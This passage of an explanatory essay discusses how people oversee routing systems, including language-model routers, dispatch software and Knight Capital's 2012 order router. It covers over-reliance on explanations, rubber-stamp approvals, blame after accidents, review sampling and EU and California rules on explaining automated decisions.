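Their other experiments support this account. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

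The same reasoning applies to the support desk. If the router misroutes 20 of 100 tickets and the manager needs three minutes to check each one, she spends five hours finding 20 mistakes, or 15 minutes per mistake. She will probably start approving tickets unread. If explanations cut each check to 30 seconds, she would spend two and a half minutes per mistake, which is much easier to justify.

There is also some evidence against the theory. The highlights on the book reviews did not let people verify the AI's answer, but people still did better with them when the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld also accept that an explanation can expose an obvious flaw even if it doesn't let people verify the answer. If the keyword rule sent a ticket to a human because the customer had ordered a book with "lawyer" in its title, the manager would see the mistake at once, though most routing mistakes are less obvious.

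### What would verify a routing decision?

The refund ticket's score and threshold let the manager verify only that the router followed its rule. She has no reply from the large model to compare with the small model's.

Fok and Weld describe a maze puzzle with the same difficulty. An AI labels one of three exits as the nearest and draws the path to it. The path proves that someone can reach that exit, but not that the other two are further away. Their theory predicts that people would do well if they saw the shortest path to each of the three exits but would gain little from seeing only one, though they did not test this.

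At the support desk, the equivalent is to show the manager both models' replies. She can see that only one reply takes the hospital stay into account, even if she doesn't understand the router. Producing both for every ticket would cost more than always using the large model, so the shop could do it only for complaints and a random sample. A cascade makes part of this check cheaper because the small model has already written a draft, which she can read before deciding whether to pay for a second one.

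Dispatchers can compare the estimated driving times for different assignments, even though they can't send two drivers to the same job to see who does better. In the example with two drivers, a dispatcher who thinks the nearer driver should have taken job 1 only has to compare the software's total of 11 minutes with the 16 minutes for his own assignment. With ten drivers, he couldn't check every possible assignment, but he could still check the one he prefers. If the estimated driving times were right, he would learn whether his assignment was better than the software's, but not whether a third was better than both.

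Even a good routing policy will get some tickets wrong. Fok and Weld object to judging people by whether they happened to follow the AI when it was right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the AI, even if it turns out to be wrong. By the same logic, one bad reply to a customer doesn't show that the manager was wrong to accept the router's choice, so the shop has to look at many of her decisions together.

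Blocking some overrides is one way to measure their value. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this with prices at the online retailer Zalando, in an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. Profits rose when they blocked some of the price changes that staff had proposed. They had selected changes that were predicted to do worse than the rest, so the result doesn't show that staff's changes were bad in general.

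A support desk can let every override go through and still measure whether the manager's choices improve replies. Each time she overrides the router, the desk can have both models write a reply, send the customer the one from the model she chose, and keep the other. Later, a colleague who doesn't know which model wrote which reply picks the better one. If the colleague prefers the manager's choice in 70 of 100 cases, her overrides are helping. If the figure is around 50, they make no difference to quality, and if most of them send tickets to the large model, the desk is paying more without getting better replies. To test whether explanations help, the desk could show her the router's reasons for only some tickets and check whether her overrides are better on those.

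## What happens to oversight when no explanation is available?

Sometimes the support manager has no explanation to judge, because the provider withholds the router's reasons or nobody knows them. She is still responsible for where the tickets go. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe what a person in her position needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

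- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and pick an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and then do it, which is difficult if she is exhausted or the job is so dull that her mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and no other goal, such as keeping costs down, gets in the way.

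A missing explanation directly damages only epistemic access, and only part of it. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task. The manager can read the refund ticket, see that the small model's reply ignored the hospital stay, and send the ticket to the large model without knowing why the ticket scored 0.58. But to prevent the same mistake on other tickets, she needs to know which ones are at risk and whether a lower threshold would help, and that is much harder to work out without an explanation.

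Her power to intervene is the same with or without an explanation. When the biology check redirected the ticket with the discharge letter, she learned the category but couldn't switch off the check.

The lack of an explanation can also indirectly weaken the other two conditions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad decision stand if they think they couldn't justify changing it. A manager who senses that a ticket went to the wrong model, but can't say what the router got wrong, may well leave it there. Sterz and colleagues also describe "learned carelessness", in which people stop paying attention to a system that has worked well for a long time. Their paper is conceptual, so evidence for either effect has to come from elsewhere.

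### Approving everything

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person who has to approve every decision tends to approve them without real scrutiny when there are many. A recent experiment shows how easily people approve faulty work when nothing seems wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to supervise an AI agent that wrote short programs. Some programs were correct, some had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a hidden mistake but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

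Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In the other 43 they handed over a faulty program, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the mistake and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it.

A misrouted ticket, like a program with a hidden mistake, sets off no alarm. However, the participants could read and test the programs, so a missing explanation did not cause their errors. The study didn't test whether an explanation would have helped. The manager has less information than they did, and her confidence is also a poor guide to whether she has checked a ticket properly.

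A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when there was a correct program in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. The manager could choose a model for each ticket before seeing the router's choice. She could also record a reason whether she agrees or disagrees with the router, so that approving a ticket no longer saves her paperwork. A colleague could then check a sample of her approvals. How well this works in a busy office is uncertain because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their jobs.

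### Overriding by guesswork

A manager who intervenes without knowing the cause can do more harm than one who approves everything. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as an example. After a fault in the plant's water supply, the reactor shut itself down and a valve opened to release pressure. The valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away.

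The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. They had the power to intervene and were trying to prevent an accident, but they had the wrong information.

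Misleading feedback can also make a correct action look like a mistake. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

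At the support desk, the manager might notice that several complaints involve short tickets and start sending every short ticket to the large model. If the cause is a failed search for the returns policy, the shop will pay more for replies that are just as bad. And if complaints fall that week because fewer parcels arrived damaged, she will think her guess was right.

### Knight Capital's runaway router

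On 1 August 2012, the order router of the American stockbroker Knight Capital traded out of control for about 45 minutes. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight lost over $460 million. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

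The router, called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The fault had been years in the making:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the software. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
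3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The code had gone into use that morning, so they probably suspected it. But without it, the same setting switched on Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

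A clue was available before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large number of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But nothing automatically enforced the limit, and the account held shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new shares had come from.

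SMARS was ordinary code, not AI, so the case doesn't show that learned routers are likely to fail this way or that an opaque router is more dangerous than a readable one. Every step had an exact explanation, which investigators later set out in a few paragraphs. But the staff didn't have that explanation during the 45 minutes when they needed it, and readable code doesn't help much if nobody can find the relevant part in time.

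The case also shows that an operator can do a lot without knowing the cause. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in, and would have seen a few hundred orders turning into millions. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the trading. The SEC also found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

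Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

When a system fails and nobody can yet explain why, people tend to blame whoever was operating it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

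Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had built a control room that didn't show what was happening in the reactor.

Elish describes the same pattern after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was also switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was partly to blame because she had been looking down,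 but she was not the only cause.

People did not blame the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators couldn't have known the machine had malfunctioned, and the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first few days after an accident, before anyone has an explanation. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

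Operators themselves may not feel responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than people with one. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has enough power, knowledge and self-control to do it, so in their view an operator who doesn't feel responsible can be right.

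The support desk's records could make the manager look more responsible than she was. If the log shows that she approved the refund ticket's route, but not that she had ten seconds to decide and was given no explanation for the route, a reader will conclude that the mistake was hers. The shop can avoid this by recording what she could see, how long she had and what else she could have chosen.

The SEC charged Knight for having no second check and no adequate limits on the router, rather than treating the failure as one technician's mistake. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

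### Controls that work without a reason

Operators can do a lot of useful oversight without asking why a system made any one decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs from "systemic oversight", in which people look for patterns across many cases and then change how the organisation uses the system. In the paper's example, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. If the AI makes too many mistakes, a committee can limit its use to certain groups of patients, or a clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions affected and report the problem to the vendor, even if neither knows why it misread the scans.

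The support desk can similarly limit the permitted routes, for example by sending every ticket that mentions an illness to a human before the router sees it. The manager only has to know which mistakes would be serious. The rule will miss customers who describe an illness in words the rule doesn't include, and it will add to the human agents' queue.

The shop can also request dated model versions instead of moving aliases. Then the provider can't switch it to a new version without the shop's knowledge, at least until the old one is withdrawn. This doesn't control everything the provider does, and it would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 misrouting.

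Comparing outcomes by route can reveal a problem that no single ticket would. Suppose 4% of the small model's replies lead to complaints and 6% of the large model's do. The large model may be worse, or the router may be sending it the angriest customers. For a fair comparison, the shop could ignore the router for a random 2% of tickets and choose the model by coin toss. It should also watch the share of tickets that goes to each model. If the large model normally gets a third of the tickets and one morning gets a tenth, the shop should investigate, even if nobody has complained.

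To replay past cases, the shop keeps a few hundred old tickets, runs them through the router every week, and checks whether any change route. Tickets that scored close to the threshold are the most useful, because a small change in the router will move them first. A replay can't detect a fault that depends on how busy the servers are. The shop should remove personal details from the tickets before storing them.

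Finally, the operator can stop the router or revert to an earlier version. Stopping it might mean sending every ticket to the large model, or to human agents, until someone finds the fault. Reverting is riskier, as Knight's staff discovered when they removed the new code, so the shop should test the old version with its current software ahead of time. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a stop and who can order one, so that staff can act before they have diagnosed the fault. An ambulance service can't pause its work, so its dispatchers need regular practice at assigning ambulances by hand.

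### How many tickets should somebody review?

Random reviews can find mistakes that nobody has complained about. If a share m of all tickets goes to the wrong place and somebody reviews n tickets at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one misrouted ticket is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

A sample of 100 tickets has a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted ticket if 0.8% of tickets are misrouted, the rate at which Anthropic's misrouting began. Raising that chance to 95% takes 373 reviews. At 16%, the rate in Anthropic's worst hour, 20 reviews give a 97% chance.

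The reviewer must also recognise the mistake when she sees it. If she spots a share r of the misrouted tickets she reads, m in the formula becomes m × r. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who spots 40%, about the share of hidden mistakes that participants fixed in the programming experiment.

| Tickets misrouted | Mistakes the reviewer recognises | Chance of spotting at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
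|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 55% with 100 reviews | 373 |
| 0.8% | 40% | 27% with 100 reviews | 935 |
| 16% | All | 97% with 20 reviews | 18 |
| 16% | 40% | 73% with 20 reviews | 46 |

Improving the reviewer's judgement, for instance by showing her both models' replies, can therefore save hundreds of reviews.

A sample with no mistakes can still leave many misrouted tickets undetected. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in a sample of 100 tickets, she can be 95% confident only that the misrouted share is below about 3%. On a desk that handles 10,000 tickets a week, almost 300 could still be misrouted each week.

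The formula also holds only if the reviewer picks each ticket independently and the misrouted share stays the same. If one customer's messages all go to the same wrong server, reviewing ten of them reveals little more than reviewing one, so the reviewer should pick from many conversations. Short faults are also easy to miss, because twenty reviews spread evenly over a day include, on average, fewer than one ticket from any given hour. They would probably miss a fault that misrouted 16% of tickets for an hour. Random reviews are better for finding slow, steady faults, but an automatic alarm on the share of tickets taking each route is better for sudden ones, if the operator can see the routes.

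### Can tested reliability replace an explanation?

Some people argue that an operator doesn't need an explanation if careful tests have shown that the system works. Their best examples come from medicine, where results were a better guide than explanations in two cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because of a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

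*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that choosing a less accurate medical system because people can understand it will harm patients, and may amount to a "lethal prejudice".

In a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a neural network predicted patients' risk of death more accurately than simpler models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it might have turned away the people who needed it most. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

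Defenders of tested reliability reply that the network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for an untested decision. This is fair, but it makes the standard for a router much harder to meet. A test on old records would not have revealed the danger, because doctors had already sent those patients to intensive care. The hospital would have to test what happens to patients when the router makes the choice.

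Other people hold that some decisions should not be automated without reasons, however accurate the system is on average. A router's 95% accuracy wouldn't help a customer who thinks she is in the other 5%, but a reason might let her show that the router had missed something. In a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

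An imperfect explanation may also be better than none. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. The experiments on over-reliance cast doubt on whether such explanations reliably improve decisions. Helping a doctor justify a decision is a benefit only if the explanation is faithful.

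The two sides disagree partly because one is thinking about choosing a system and the other about investigating a failure. When an ambulance service chooses a router, it should care most about whether patients get help sooner, since nobody has time to read an explanation during a call. If a patient later dies after a long wait, the family will want to know why that ambulance came from so far away, and an average response time won't explain that. The service therefore needs to test the router before using it and keep records that allow it to investigate afterwards.

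For routers between language models, the argument from reliability often fails because nobody has shown the router to be reliable. None of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested beat their random baseline. A shop that wants to rely on test results instead of explanations would have to test the router on its own tickets, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the router or the models behind it.

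## What must an operator be able to explain by law?

The support manager may also have a legal duty to explain a routing decision. In the European Union (EU), this duty depends mostly on how the decision affects people and much less on how the router works. Three EU laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes using people's personal data, the Platform Work Directive covers companies that assign jobs through an app, and the AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. California's privacy rules offer a comparison from outside the EU.

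| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | Which routing decisions | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation in charge of the data, usually the operator | The person the decision is about | Those software makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform | People who work through it | Those software makes or supports, including who gets which job | 2 December 2026, where national law is in place |
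| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | The provider | The operator | High-risk ones, such as ambulance dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The operator | Workers and others affected | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The operator | A person the decision harms | The same, if the effects are significant | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
| California's rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Consumers, including workers | Those that replace human judgement on jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare | 1 January 2027 |

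### Which decisions does the GDPR cover?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

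These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the refund ticket, the controller is the shop, even though the router runs on the provider's computers.

Sending the ticket to a small model probably doesn't significantly affect the customer by itself, but refusing her refund might. If it does, and no person took part in the refusal, the shop may have to explain it.

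A score can also count as the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Suppose the shop's small model always applies the standard refund policy and only the large model can make exceptions. The refund would then depend almost entirely on the router's score of 0.58. The customer could argue by analogy that the shop must explain the routing decision too, but she might lose because SCHUFA concerned credit scores.

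The customer's hospital stay is health data, and Article 22(4) forbids a company to base such a decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards in either case. So the shop would normally need the customer's explicit consent before software alone could take her illness into account, as she would like. It can avoid this requirement by having a person decide.

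### What counts as an explanation?

The leading judgment is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

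A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what an agency had to tell a woman about how it had scored her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The CJEU instead held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. It can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. For a profile like this one, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

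That last option is the counterfactual test that the accountant needed for the premium customer's ticket. If the shop had to explain the refund ticket's route, the customer would learn almost nothing about her own data from "0.58 against a threshold of 0.60". The explanation "The system would have chosen a more capable model if you had written within the return period" would be much closer to what the CJEU describes, provided the shop had tested it on the version of the router that handled her ticket.

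The explanation must also be faithful, because the duty concerns the procedure "actually applied". The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it gave the customer and the profile that led to the refusal.

The agency had also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The CJEU rejected this general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. In the two-driver example, a judge could examine the details of job 2 without passing them to the customer at job 1.

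### The Uber and Ola rulings

Two years earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same GDPR articles to vehicle routing. Drivers from the UK and Portugal had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands, where both had European offices. Some wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers and managed their work. Others wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud.

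In 2021, a lower court found no proof that Uber's matching system affected drivers significantly enough to require an explanation by law. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 and ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data in automated decisions about matching and pay. It also ordered Ola to explain matters such as the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified their refusal to explain.

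The drivers did not get everything they wanted. The companies had to explain the main factors in their decisions, but they did not have to hand over the algorithms themselves, and they could protect passengers' identities.

Uber argued that software alone had not made the deactivation decisions, because its staff had reviewed them. The court found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The same reasoning could apply to a support manager who approves a hundred tickets without reading them, so having her name in the log would not necessarily take the decisions outside Article 22.

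The drivers had won an order for an explanation, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not properly complied with the part about deactivated drivers and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

### What must platforms tell their workers?

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through an app. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so it still applies when a person clicks "approve". It expressly includes decisions about workers' access to assignments. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

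Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers in writing which kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. It must provide this information by a worker's first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask.

Under Article 11, a worker can ask for a spoken or written explanation of any individual decision that the software made or supported, and the platform must name a contact person competent to discuss the reasons. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

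Driver B, who got job 1 because he was so far from job 2, would need both articles. The platform could satisfy much of Article 9 by telling him that it minimises total driving time across all jobs. That is correct but doesn't explain why he got job 1. Under Article 11 he could ask why, and a true answer would have to mention job 2, though it needn't identify the customer there.

Article 11 has an exception for workers who also count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms. This may exclude some self-employed people.

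Article 10 requires a human to decide on suspensions and dismissals. The platform must also employ enough people with the training and authority to oversee and override its automated decisions, and must protect them from punishment for doing so. It must evaluate, at least every two years, how those decisions affect workers. This oversight may not work well, because people readily approve decisions they haven't checked. Breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can bring fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

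A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch (2026) found in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and the court can fine them, but until a country passes its law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR, as the Amsterdam drivers did.

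Countries that met the deadline may have done only what they had to. Estonia planned a minimal version, but an official told the business news site dv.ee, in *Платформы довольны* (2026), that workers would gain the right to know how algorithms affect the tasks they are given, their pay and their access to work.

### Which routers does the AI Act treat as high-risk?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, many of which appear in a list called Annex III. Three entries concern routing:

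- systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits;
- systems that classify emergency calls, or send out police, fire or medical services or set their order of priority;
- systems that triage emergency patients.

Most routing between language models is not on any of these lists. Choosing between a small and a large model for a refund ticket is not high-risk, and the articles below don't require the shop to explain the choice to anyone. Article 50 separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to name the model or say why it was chosen.

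The same desk's router could still be high-risk if it gives difficult callers to the human agents with the best record of calming people down, because it is then allocating work by individual behaviour. Giving the next call to whichever agent is free would probably not count. A language-model router can also become part of a high-risk system, for example if a hospital uses it in software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

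For high-risk systems, the main duties on explanation are as follows:

- Article 12 requires the provider to build a system that automatically records events, so that people can trace how it operated.
- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system clear enough for operators to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its limits and, where relevant, its ability to explain that output.
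- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the operator to assign competent people to that oversight, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and other affected people that it uses the system.
- Article 86 lets a person ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

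Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover. If an ambulance dispatcher followed the software's order of priority and a patient waited too long, the patient could ask what part the software played in the decision. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already gives the same right.

These duties were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

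The amendments postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but they did not change the starting date of Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a patient who relied on it before December 2027 would probably fail.

If a private company's dispatch system is in use before the new date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A public ambulance service could therefore keep using its present software for more than three years without having to give anyone these explanations.

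### California's rules on automated decisions

Businesses must comply with the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, healthcare and work, including the allocation of work. As in the EU, they do not cover an ordinary choice between two language models.

A covered business has to tell people about the technology before using it on them and, in many cases, let them opt out. If someone asks afterwards, the business must explain why it used the technology, how the logic worked and what the outcome was in their case, but it may leave out trade secrets. In the EU, it would have to give an authority or a court any information it withheld as a trade secret.

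The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the word "solely" in the GDPR, but it leads to much the same result as the Amsterdam ruling. Under both, a manager who approves decisions without reading them doesn't count as involved.

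### Can an operator comply with a rented router?

Uber could look up whatever the Amsterdam court ordered it to explain, but an operator that rents its router can be required to give the same kind of explanation with far less information.

Under the GDPR, a provider that handles personal data for the shop must agree by contract to help the shop, as far as possible, answer people's requests. That doesn't guarantee the shop a score, a threshold or an old version of the router. None of the eight platforms in Schmalbach's survey documented a complete record of how an answer was routed.

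Without the provider's help, the shop still knows what data it sent and which settings it chose, and it can run counterfactual tests. If the router is simple and hasn't changed since, this may be enough for the kind of explanation the CJEU described. But if the provider has replaced the router, the shop can't show what procedure it "actually applied" to last month's ticket. The CJEU did not consider a controller whose supplier refuses to answer, but a court seems unlikely to excuse the shop, since it chose the supplier. A data protection authority can demand information directly from the provider, so it might learn about the 0.58 before the shop does.

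The Platform Work Directive has a similar gap. A small delivery firm might rent its dispatch software, but Articles 9 to 11 put the duties on the platform. A court can order the platform to disclose only evidence "which lies in its control", and that may not include the supplier's scores. The AI Act likewise requires an operator to keep only the logs under its own control.

The AI Act does more to make suppliers cooperate. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

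An operator that turns an ordinary router into a high-risk one may have to explain a router it can't inspect. If a private ambulance company used a general-purpose language-model router to prioritise emergency calls, the law would treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Articles 12 to 14. The original vendor would normally have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified, perhaps in one sentence of its terms of service, that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system.

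Operators therefore need to settle these questions before they buy. A useful contract would require the provider to keep the score, threshold and version for each decision for as long as people can complain, rerun disputed cases on the original version, give notice of changes, and answer a regulator's questions. A large hospital may be able to insist on such terms, but a small online shop usually has to accept the provider's standard ones. The shop's safest course is to let software route the tickets but have a person read each one before the shop refuses a refund.
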